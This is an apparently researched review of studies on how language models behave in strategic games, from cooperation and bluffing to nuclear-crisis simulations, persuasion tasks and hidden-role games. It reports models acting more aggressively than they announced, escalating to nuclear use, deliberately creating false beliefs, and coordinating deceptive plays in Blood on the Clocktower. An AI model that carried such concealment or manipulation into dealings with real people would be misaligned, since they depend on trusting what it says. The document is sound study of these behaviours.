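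Neither trend simply continued. GPT-5.4 was back at 48.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 35.7%, down from Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2%. These models are larger than the Minis and Flashes and played against different opponents, so their results don't extend the two series exactly, but they make it hard to see a steady direction in either company's training.

Claude's willingness to forgive changed too. After an opponent defected, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 40% to 63% of the time, depending on its own previous move. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time in Affonso's games. Differences between the two studies' set-ups may explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was about equally unforgiving in both.

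GPT-4o mini, which also took part in both, cooperated more than Gemini 2.5 Flash each time, although the two models cooperated far less in Affonso's games, which had a known end. A particular model may therefore have a fairly stable style that its successors do not share.

Models from the same developer and generation can also differ. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal blog test, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to save 1,000 of their own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck when the enemy civilians were American but struck in 27 of 32 trials when they were Iranian. The effect was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5.

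### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in a simulated crisis between two nuclear powers. Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simulation gave them more than two moves and let them say one thing and do another. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities, then predicted the opponent's next action. It then announced an intention publicly and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Each option had a severity value of up to 1,000, which the models did not see. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead ended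 the game.

| Model | Won–lost without a deadline | Won–lost with a deadline | Average forecast error without a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 149 |

Claude made the most accurate forecasts. GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points on average, and Gemini overestimated it by 55. The errors depend on the opponents as well as on skill, because each model had a different mix of opponents to predict, and Claude had to forecast Claude only when it played a copy of itself.

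The models often assessed themselves perceptively, but this did little to change their play. GPT-5.2 correctly wrote that it could judge its own uncertainty but had not turned this into better predictions. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened an all-out nuclear strike on the same turn.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced almost three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half of the time. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its top-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Its opponents could see this in the record of past turns but did not adjust. GPT-5.2 attributed Claude's behaviour to poor self-control and apparently did not consider that it might be deliberate.

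Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without one, it stayed restrained while it lost territory, and its most severe action in each game had a median value of 175. With a deadline, the median was 900. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack for turn 19, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, and one of the simulation's random accidents turned it into full-scale war. GPT-5.2 never chose full-scale war itself, while Gemini chose it once.

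Payne suspects that OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that human raters prefer, made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat was otherwise certain. He acknowledges that outsiders cannot prove this. The effect of the deadline is also uncertain. Games with and without deadlines used different crises, which could partly explain GPT-5.2's six wins and two losses under a deadline.

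Payne sees striking parallels with the personalities in the earlier tournaments. GPT's restraint fits, at least when there was no deadline. Claude does not fit well, since the most forgiving player of 2025 became what Payne calls a "calculating hawk". The evidence that Gemini is a "madman" who uses unpredictability as a weapon is mixed. Its actions were erratic, but its quoted boasts about being unpredictable echo its instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a decision-making style that was "intuitive with bravado". Claude wrote similar things when it played that leader. However, each model played both sides and the differences between models persisted, so the roles cannot fully explain them.

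### Escalation and the rules of the game

All three models escalated a great deal. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also found escalation in all five models it tested. One explanation is that models learn from text about war and deterrence in which threats get far more attention than compromise.

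*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) suggests that the game may matter more than the model. League and Dawson placed two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border crisis and let the players set their own aims. The players avoided war, and avoided it again when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

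They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, and they don't know which one mattered. Players had no assigned goals, and they wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. Even if they are right about escalation in general, their argument does not explain why Payne's models differed from each other under the same rules. But it suggests those differences might disappear in a game that doesn't reward the more aggressive side.

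### Offers to people and to other models

A model's generosity can also depend on who the other player appears to be. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of some money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. In theory a responder should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer almost nothing. In experiments, people usually offer 40% to 50%, and low offers risk rejection.

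Six models made offers for sums from $10 to $10,000. Araujo and Uhlig varied whether the responder was a person or an AI, and whether the model was deciding for itself or advising a person. The table gives the average offer and how much each change shifted it, in percentage points:

| Model | Average offer | Responder is a person, not an AI | Model advises a person instead of playing for itself |
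|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | +7 | −10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | −24 | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33% | +27 | −13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | about 0 | −72 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | +7 | about 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | +13 | −5 |

A single number for generosity would hide how much a model's offers depend on the situation. Llama 3.3 70B gave away nearly everything when it played for itself but was frugal when a person's money was at stake. Its average of 44% resembles ordinary human fairness but doesn't describe its behavior in either case. DeepSeek's model offered people more than it offered AIs, and Google's Gemma did the opposite.

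The two Llama models come from the same developer but responded very differently to the change of role. The study included only one model from each of the other developers, so it cannot separate the effect of the developer from the effect of model size. GPT-5 mini's low offers match the equilibrium, but they would be a poor choice against people who reject small shares.

### Changes of wording

Several studies changed the description of a game while keeping the payoffs the same. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that moralised instructions increased cooperation. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimated that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more when the story is about friends than when it is about business, although the estimate relies on rates reconstructed from earlier publications. *Understanding LLM Agent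 Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation in a game about contributing to a common fund often fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones.

These results do not rule out differences in character. If a friendlier story raised every model's cooperation by 30 points, the order of the models would stay the same. A small change that affects one model drastically is stronger evidence against such differences. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In one social dilemma, Llama 4 Scout cooperated almost always when it saw none, almost never when it saw one or two, almost always when it saw three, and never when it saw five.

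*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) added a suggested choice to the prompt and found that the wording of the suggestion mattered more than which model was used. A trivial rephrasing could shift a model from mostly ignoring the suggestion to mostly following it.

The results may also depend on whether a model chooses move by move or writes a complete strategy. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) asked recent models from three developers to write a complete strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, a much more uniform result than Affonso's.

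### What a low cooperation score can mean

GPT-5 Nano's 1.5% could reflect a lack of skill, a disposition, or a particular reading of the instructions. It might fail to predict that a partner like tit for tat will punish defection and reward cooperation, and so earn 14 points instead of a possible 32. It might predict this but still tend not to trust its partner. Or it might treat the game as a game theory exam question, where the textbook answer for ten rounds is to defect every time. Its explanations use the words "optimal" and "equilibrium" more often than Claude's do, which fits the last possibility. Affonso's sample prompt lists the points for each outcome but doesn't state the player's goal, so one model could try to maximise its own points while another tries to do well by both sides.

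High scores are just as ambiguous. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini mentioned the short horizon and still cooperated in only one sampled explanation, where it miscalculated the average game length as four rounds instead of 1.33. In the same tournament, GPT-4o mini wrote that cooperating could build trust if the game continued, while acknowledging that it probably wouldn't. The prompt had told both models to maximise their own score, so their cooperation here looks more like error than kindness.

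In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time when they kept the same partner and 29% when their partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round under both conditions, so its cooperation with a fixed partner is not evidence that it was responding to the benefits of a lasting relationship.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a model to predict its opponent's reply to each move and by stating the goal in several ways. If the model predicts the replies wrongly, its problem is at least partly a lack of skill. If its cooperation changes sharply when the prompt says "maximise your own points" or "maximise the joint total", the original score mostly reflected how it understood the task. If equally accurate models with the same goal still differ when the wording varies, that would be a difference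 in character. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal and the cover story but did not do so at scale.

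## Whether models adapt to the opponent they face

A player can do well at many games by playing an equilibrium strategy, which doesn't require modeling the opponent. But such a strategy can fail to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes, as GPT-6 Astra did when it bluffed against a model that always called.

Researchers can test whether a model has a picture of its opponent by keeping the rules fixed and changing the opponent. A model that has one should change its moves in ways that improve its results, instead of making the same moves against everybody as it would without one. In a stricter test, researchers also ask the model to predict the opponent's move, then check whether the prediction matches what the opponent does and whether the model's own move fits the prediction. Many studies instead measure how many steps of reasoning a model's move would require.

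### How many steps models take

Kader and Lee had three standard models and three thinking models play classic games, collecting 100 sets of answers from each. They fitted a cognitive hierarchy, assuming that the number of steps varies around an average, τ (tau). The share of players who take *k* steps is then:

$$f(k) = \frac{\tau^k e^{-\tau}}{k!}$$

If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps and 33% take one, which gives the 40:60 mixture in the earlier example.

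One game was "guess two thirds of the average", with 11 players. In a second, two players each aim for a multiple of the other's guess. Suppose A must guess between 100 and 900 and aims for half of B's guess, while B must guess between 100 and 500 and aims for 1.5 times A's. If A expects B to guess at random, B's average is 300 and A should guess 150. If A expects B to reason one step, B assumes that A guesses at random, with an average of 500. B would then aim for 1.5 × 500 = 750 but stop at the limit of 500, so A should guess 250.

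The table gives the estimates of τ:

| Player | Two thirds of the average | Four thirds of the average | Two-player guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | – |
| o1-preview (thinking) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.51 |
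| People | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

In the original game, each thinking model took more steps than the standard model from the same developer. The estimates are rough, though. The interval runs from 0 to 4.23 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0 to 1.09 for people.

When the target was four thirds of the average, each step of reasoning raised the guess, from 50 to 67, 89 and then 100. The reasoning is the same as in the familiar version, but only o1-preview showed any sign of it. Kader and Lee suggest that training text mostly covers versions in which the numbers go down. If so, the models' apparent depth of reasoning in the familiar version came partly from already knowing it.

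The models also did poorly in the money request game. Two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is the safe choice, 19 is the best response to 20, 18 to 19, and so on. People mostly asked for 18 or 17. Only Gemini's thinking model did about as well as people by this measure. The others mostly chose without a clear pattern or stopped at 19 or 20, which would have been too few steps against these people.

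Kader and Lee also had each model play ten rounds of the averaging game against copies of itself, and reported the average and the target after every round. All the models except Gemini 1.5 Flash ended up guessing close to 0, and the thinking models got there faster. This is a form of adaptation, but a player could do the same by always guessing two thirds of the last average, without considering what anyone else believes.

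### Measuring choices that contain mistakes

Players do not always choose the best action, even when they know what the others will do. Economists often describe this with a quantal response, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}}$$

Here *u*(*a*) is the payoff the player expects from action *a*, and λ (lambda) is how strongly payoffs affect the choice. Suppose one action is worth 3 points and another 2. With λ = 0, the player chooses at random and takes the better action 50% of the time. With λ = 1 this rises to 73%, and with λ = 3 to 95%. Players make a mistake less often when it loses them more points. If the worse action is worth 0 instead of 2, a player with λ = 1 takes the better action 95% of the time.

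The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. Counting payoffs in cents instead of dollars makes them 100 times larger, so λ must be 100 times smaller to describe the same behaviour. λ also depends on what researchers assume the player expects from the opponent, because *u*(*a*) includes that expectation.

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models on 13 small matrix games, using a method that combines quantal response with levels of reasoning. The paper estimated each model's depth of reasoning, τ, from how often it chose each action in 30 choices per game. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest overall, but not in every game. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.55 in a game about cooperation and 0.08 in a competitive one.

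Some of these scores measure a model's disposition as much as its depth of reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the games used, every player above level 0 should defect, so a model that cooperates scores near 0 however carefully it has thought about its partner. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.14 in that game, which may only mean that it often cooperated.

The reasoning traces reveal more about how the models treated their opponents. In the cooperation game, both players get 8 if both take a risky option and 5 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. The risky option therefore has the higher average payoff only if the partner chooses it more than five times in six. But o1 usually chose the safe option by comparing the worst outcomes, 0 and 5, a method that requires no estimate of what the partner will do. o3-mini more often predicted the other player's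 move and responded to it. DeepSeek-R1 assumed that the other player would pursue their own payoff, an assumption that suited cooperative games better than competitive ones.

Models did not reliably make better decisions when they wrote longer reasoning traces. Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote their shortest traces in the games they were best at, and in competitive games DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly questioned its own reasoning without improving its choice. Jia and colleagues also told models without built-in reasoning to work step by step. Claude 3 Opus improved after correcting an arithmetic mistake, but GPT-4o got worse after wrongly assuming that its opponent only wanted to harm it. A model may write more because a game is hard for it, so the comparison of trace lengths does not prove that longer reasoning is useless. In GENSTRAT, more reasoning effort was associated with somewhat better results.

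### An estimate that did not survive

Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted λ for seven models using 1,855 plays of four games and an auction. The first version of their paper, published in March 2026, compared the results with estimates for people. They have since withdrawn that comparison. They also withdrew the λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which came from empty answers that the software had recorded as defections.

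The remaining estimates of λ for the Prisoner's Dilemma were all about 0, the value for random play, even though the models cooperated around 90% of the time. The formula assumes that players prefer defection, so no positive value of λ can fit steady cooperation.

In another game, each player secretly gets a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. A challenger gains 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation. If a share *p* of claims are bluffs, a challenge gains 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above one third. A good player should therefore challenge frequent bluffers more often than honest opponents.

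Only five models gave enough valid answers in this game, and their λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. These figures mean little because Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated them with payoffs that differ from the game's. A simpler model, in which each language model bluffs at its own fixed rate, predicted new choices at least as well as quantal response or equilibrium play. The data therefore provide no evidence that the language models adjusted their bluffing to their opponents. Pechon-Elkins and Chun note that a proper test would need scripted opponents.

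The bluffing rates also depended on the prompt's wording. With low numbers, GPT-4o mini bluffed 8% of the time when the prompt described the game as a story, and about 66% of the time when the description was formal or bare. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time with all three prompts, so which model bluffed more depended on the prompt. The cause is uncertain because only the story version used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the range of permitted claims more prominently. Estimates of λ also rose and fell between successive versions of models, but these estimates came from the older, less reliable analysis.

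### Whether moves match beliefs

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separated what a model believes about its opponent from how it acts on that belief. They first told eight models how deeply the opponent reasoned and checked whether the models chose the best response. They used the averaging game, the money request game and a new game with no story, in which one player chooses a letter from A to F and the other a letter from K to P.

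In the new game, the best responses form a chain: B is the best response to K, O to B, E to O, M to E, and A to M. The chain ends there because A and M are best responses to each other. A model cannot recite the answer from a textbook, so it has to work it out from the payoff table.

Most of the models, especially the thinking ones, could follow such chains of reasoning for many steps. In the averaging game, most of their errors came from arithmetic. GENSTRAT's test with disclosed opponents supports the same conclusion.

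Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli then let the models form their own beliefs and changed only the description of the opponent. The table shows the level each model most often used in the averaging game, where "equilibrium" means that it reasoned all the way to 0:

| Model | Opponent not described | A person | A language model | An expert | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2 | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
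| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 3 | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| OpenAI o3-mini | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek V3 | equilibrium | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
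| Mistral Small 3.2 | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | 5 | equilibrium |

All eight models reasoned less deeply against a person than against a copy of themselves. The rules were the same, so the difference must come from what the models assumed about the opponent. Some traces included reasons, for instance that a language model learns from human data and would probably go one level further than people do. In another run of the game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking reached its eventual answer, kept reasoning, and then returned to that answer in 37% of trials. OpenAI's o3 did so in 21%.

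This is the clearest evidence that models form different beliefs about different opponents, but it does not show that these beliefs help them win. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli describe their framework as covering two-player games. If the averaging game also had two players, guessing 0 could never lose, so a model gained nothing by guessing 22 against a person. The models were also given only descriptions of their opponents, so nobody checked the models' beliefs against real play.

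In the money request game, the best responses cycle from 20 down to 11 and back to 20. The models did not follow this cycle, and most settled on one or two numbers, often at an end of the range. Making their output more random hardly changed this. Some named the equilibrium, which requires a player to mix several numbers, but kept choosing one of them. GPT-6 Astra similarly rarely varied its answers in GENSTRAT.

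### Too many steps against people

The February 2026 reports that models are too rational for human opponents are based on *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025). In that study, five models played 16 versions of the averaging game from earlier experiments with people, 50 times each. Dolan (2026) gives some of the results in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*. When the target was two thirds of the average, people guessed 36.73 on average, and the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24.

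A lower guess takes more steps of reasoning, but it is not a better guess. With people averaging 36.73, the target is about 24.5, so a guess of 22 is close and a guess of 3 misses by more than 20. The player who guesses 3 has followed the logic further but understood the other players less well, because most of them stop after a step or two.

The models differed in how well their guesses suited human opponents. When the target was half the average, people guessed about 27, so the best guess against them was about 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4 came very close, averaging 12.72, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.00. Individual guesses may have varied widely around these averages, but "too rational" describes Llama much better than Claude. Among Llama models of different sizes, the larger ones guessed closer to 0, so a more capable model may do worse against people in this game.

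The models seemed able to imitate shallower players on request. When the prompt told them to act as someone who was angry or tended not to reflect, they guessed higher, as such people do. The table above suggests that whether they also account for these differences when predicting other players often depends on the prompt saying who those players are. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, went from equilibrium play to level 2 when told that its opponent was a person.

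A guess near 0 may be sensible for a model that expects to face copies of itself. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people tend to expect rational play from a model, so they may also change their guesses when they know they are playing one. A fair test has to tell the model who its opponents are and then score its guess against their guesses. *BehaviorBench* (2026) scores models against records of real people's play, which few earlier studies did.

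When the game had only two players, the models had the opposite problem and reasoned about the opponent unnecessarily. Alekseenko and colleagues found no trace in which a model explained that 0 is always safe with two players. Instead, the models arrived at low guesses by estimating what the other player would choose.

Training may be part of the reason models don't adapt by default. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary reinforcement learning improves a model's own play in isolation. They added a training term that estimates how a change in the model's play would alter what the other player learns to do, and how that would affect the model's reward. Two small open models trained this way on word games did better than conventionally trained ones, including on games outside their training. Higher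 scores alone don't show that the models understood their opponents better, and nobody has reported the same test on a frontier model.

### Poker with a notebook

A model that meets an opponent only once has to rely on a description of that opponent or on general assumptions about people. With repeated play, it could learn the opponent's habits, but only if information carries over from one round to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research on strategic behaviour has used plain models that work from a script, without tools.

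In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play up to 100 hands of Texas Hold'em per session. In 10 of the 20 sessions, each copy could keep a file of notes between hands, and in the other 10 it could not write any files. Half of the sessions in each group included advice on poker strategy.

A language model graded the players' notes from 0, for nothing about any opponent, to 5, for a note about what an opponent thinks of the writer. Players with memory usually began with labels such as "aggressive", and by hands 8 to 15 they were predicting what an opponent would do in a particular situation. Some also wrote about how an opponent saw them, as in "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". Players without poker advice wrote notes of about the same depth. Players without memory scored 0 in every session.

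Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for this behaviour. But they measured it by grading the players' notes, and they did not let players without memory write any. Those players would have scored 0 even if they had modelled their opponents while reasoning about a hand. The same problem affects the finding that only players with memory bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold, since identifying such a bluff requires a record of what the player expected.

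The players' actions are better evidence, but they are less clear. Players with memory followed a standard chart of starting hands 67% of the time, against 79% for those without. Lin and Hou read this as a deliberate departure from optimal play to exploit opponents. But the chart is a cautious guide for larger tables, and good play with three people is much looser. After first labelling an opponent, a player changed its play about twice as much as players without memory did after an arbitrary point, but one of the statistical tests found no significant difference.

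The notes were also not very accurate. Of 56 labels, 55% were right about the direction in which an opponent differed from the rest of the table, a result that could easily occur by chance. Stronger labels tended to go to players who differed more, with a correlation of 0.36, so the notes may have been more reliable for identifying unusual opponents than for describing them.

All the players were copies of one Claude model, so the result doesn't show whether GPT or Gemini models would use a notebook the same way. A player can also often predict a copy of itself by working out what it would do with the same cards, which would fail against an opponent that plays differently. A stronger experiment would seat models from several families together, give only some of them a memory, and have all of them write down their predictions during each hand. If the models with memory predicted better and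 won more chips from the same opponents, that would show that the notes helped them play as well as describing the game.

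## Whether the skill appears in live games and conversation

Poker players can mislead each other only through their bets. In games played with words, a player also has to decide what to say, and a remark that helps one listener may give something away to another. Researchers can see why a model failed much more easily in the simplest of these games than in a long game with many players.

### A partner and an eavesdropper

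*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game for three players. Alice and Bob are a team and share four numbered keywords, such as star, jazz, thunder and plane. Each turn, Alice draws a code of three different digits and gives a public hint for each digit. For the code 2-3-4, she might say "bass, Zeus, takeoff". Bob and Eve, who doesn't know the keywords, each guess the code, and then everyone sees the code. Eve wins once she has guessed two codes correctly or Bob has missed two. Alice and Bob win if they survive eight turns.

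On the first turn Eve has one chance in 24 of guessing correctly, but she remembers which hints went with which digit. After "lightning" and "Zeus" for digit 3, she will expect another word about storms. Alice could try "applause", which Eve might not connect with digit 3, but Bob might think it refers to jazz. To choose correctly, Bob has to consider what Alice expects Eve to believe, which is second-order theory of mind. The game requires no arithmetic and little record-keeping, so few other weaknesses could explain a failure.

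Lupu and colleagues compared language models with two older programs, GloVe and Word2Vec, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The program playing Alice picks a hint from the 16 words closest to the keyword, and the program playing Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword. Teams of these programs did better than every team of language models tested.

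That comparison overstates the programs' skill, because two copies of GloVe have identical associations and Bob can decode Alice's hints without modelling her. When the researchers let Alice choose from more distant words, teams of identical programs did even better, but a GloVe Alice and a Word2Vec Bob usually failed. For example, "oil" is GloVe's 50th closest hint for "fire" but is not among Word2Vec's closest thousand.

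The comparison with people is more informative. Pairs of people played ten games against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve, and the researchers then replayed the human Alice's hints with different models as Bob. Two missed codes end a game, so 20 is the worst possible total:

| Bob | Codes missed in 10 games | Games won | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 12.7 | 17% | 6.6 |
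| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3% | 4.7 |
| GloVe | 20 | 0% | 3.1 |

Although there were only ten games and Alice had chosen her hints for a human partner, most of the models clearly interpreted her hints less accurately than a person did. They did better as Eve, with DeepSeek-R1 intercepting 15 codes, Claude 14 and Llama about 8. A small Llama model that other researchers had trained on theory-of-mind stories did slightly worse in both roles than the same model without that training.

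### The thinking models that did worse

Lupu and colleagues also used the game to test individual abilities. In one test, Eve, the eavesdropper, guessed the four keywords. Separate prompts then revealed the keywords and asked what she had believed before, or what a second eavesdropper would believe. Most models did well on the easy version, which accepted any answer that differed from the real keywords. The strict version accepted only Eve's own earlier guess, and no model gave it more than 10% of the time. Because the later prompts didn't show Eve that guess, the strict version mostly tested whether she could reproduce it.

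In another test, Alice gave her hints and then predicted what Eve would guess. Eve found the code about 52% of the time. On nearly every turn, every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would find it, even on the first turn, when she could only guess at random. Reminding the models that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. A model that really expected Eve to find the code should have chosen different hints.

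Llama predicted Eve's exact guess less often than the other models did, but this doesn't count much against it. A model can match her guess every time she intercepts by always predicting the correct code, without taking into account what she knows. If it instead predicts that she will fail, it has to pick which of 23 wrong codes she will choose.

Surprisingly, Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, did better on these tests overall than two thinking models, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. The 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. The comparison fits the test of Eve's guesses, where models answered from what they themselves knew. But the finding that thinking models did worse comes from early ones and depends heavily on a single older model.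 In Ackerman's container game, newer thinking models were far better at separating their own knowledge from somebody else's.

### Persuading someone whose wishes are unknown

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could talk someone into a decision, whereas a hint in Decrypto only has to identify a word. In the paper's task, MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals. The persuader knows all the facts about the proposals, but the target lacks four of them. The persuader has to reveal the right two without stating anything false.

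In one example, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target prefers C. The target dislikes fast development and likes public trust. If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals that B slows development and increases public trust, the target chooses B. The persuader therefore fails by revealing all the information, and also by only praising A.

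When the persuader could not see what the target knew or wanted, people succeeded 29% of the time, beating OpenAI's o1-preview by 11 percentage points. The model did not do significantly better than a 10% benchmark for chance. When the persuader could see this information, o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and people 22%. The model was good at working out which facts to reveal, which people found hard even when they had all the information.

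The difference came largely from asking questions. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. The target was a program that answered such questions truthfully, so persuaders could learn a lot by asking.

Moore and colleagues think people did better because they use a causal model of other minds to decide what to ask. But some of the 124 participants never persuaded the target, while others did so every time. The target also made no inferences about why the persuader had left something out, as a person might. And o1-preview dates from September 2024, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

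### Changing beliefs without talking

A persuader can also change what someone believes by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, published in June 2026, reports how well six models and 40 people did this by moving characters and objects between rooms. The 600 tasks were set in places such as a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. Some required giving a character a false belief, or a belief about another character's belief.

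GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to do better than people, who scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers also gave the models each task as a story with questions. The results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs show how little one form of the test reveals about the other:

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs by acting |
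|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored best on the questions but worst of the four models on the actions. Riemer and colleagues described this gap between literal and functional theory of mind. GPT-5 seems to have closed the gap, though oddly, it brought about the required beliefs in 74 tasks where it got at least one of the matching questions wrong.

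People's success rate varied less between settings than GPT-5's did, which could mean that people relied on a more general ability. The evidence for this is weak, because GPT-5's rate on false-belief tasks typically differed from its average by about four percentage points, and with 88 such tasks per setting, chance alone could produce differences of that size.

People and all the models that could do the task found false beliefs harder to create than true ones, though the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other capable models. The study calls this a good sign for safety, but it doesn't show that models are reluctant to deceive. False beliefs are probably harder to create because the player has to keep a character from seeing something, which takes more planning.

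### Blood on the Clocktower

The characters in those rooms went wherever the model sent them and never became suspicious. In hidden-role games, however, the other players try to catch a liar. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) had models play one of these games, Blood on the Clocktower, at a cost of about $20,000.

The game secretly divides players into a good majority and an evil minority. The evil players know each other. One is the Demon, who kills someone each night, and the others are minions. Each day, everyone talks and votes on whom to execute. Good wins by executing the Demon, and evil wins by killing off the good players first. Every player also has a role with a special power, and many powers provide information. Evil players can claim roles they do not have, and the rules sometimes give good players false information.

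Patel ran 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which implies an expected win rate of about 92% in games between the two. This is a large improvement for seven months, although a win can come from better deception, detective work, coordination or memory for what everyone said.

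### How a sacrifice made the Demon look honest

In one game, Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, was pretending to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. Alex, a minion, was the Baron, whose power did not require him to stay alive. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him, calling himself "expendable". He said the plan would work especially well if there was an Undertaker, a good player who learns the role of anyone the town executes.

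The plan depended on a chain of beliefs:

1. Alex had to realise that the good players did not know he and Harper were partners, and that they would take an accusation between the two as a sign that they were on different sides.
2. The good players had to find Harper's claim to be the Investigator plausible enough to vote for Alex's execution.
3. The Undertaker then had to learn that Alex really was the Baron, tell the others, and be believed. This happened, and everything the Undertaker said about Alex was true.
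4. The good players had to conclude that Harper had learned this through the Investigator's power. That was false. Harper knew because evil players know each other.

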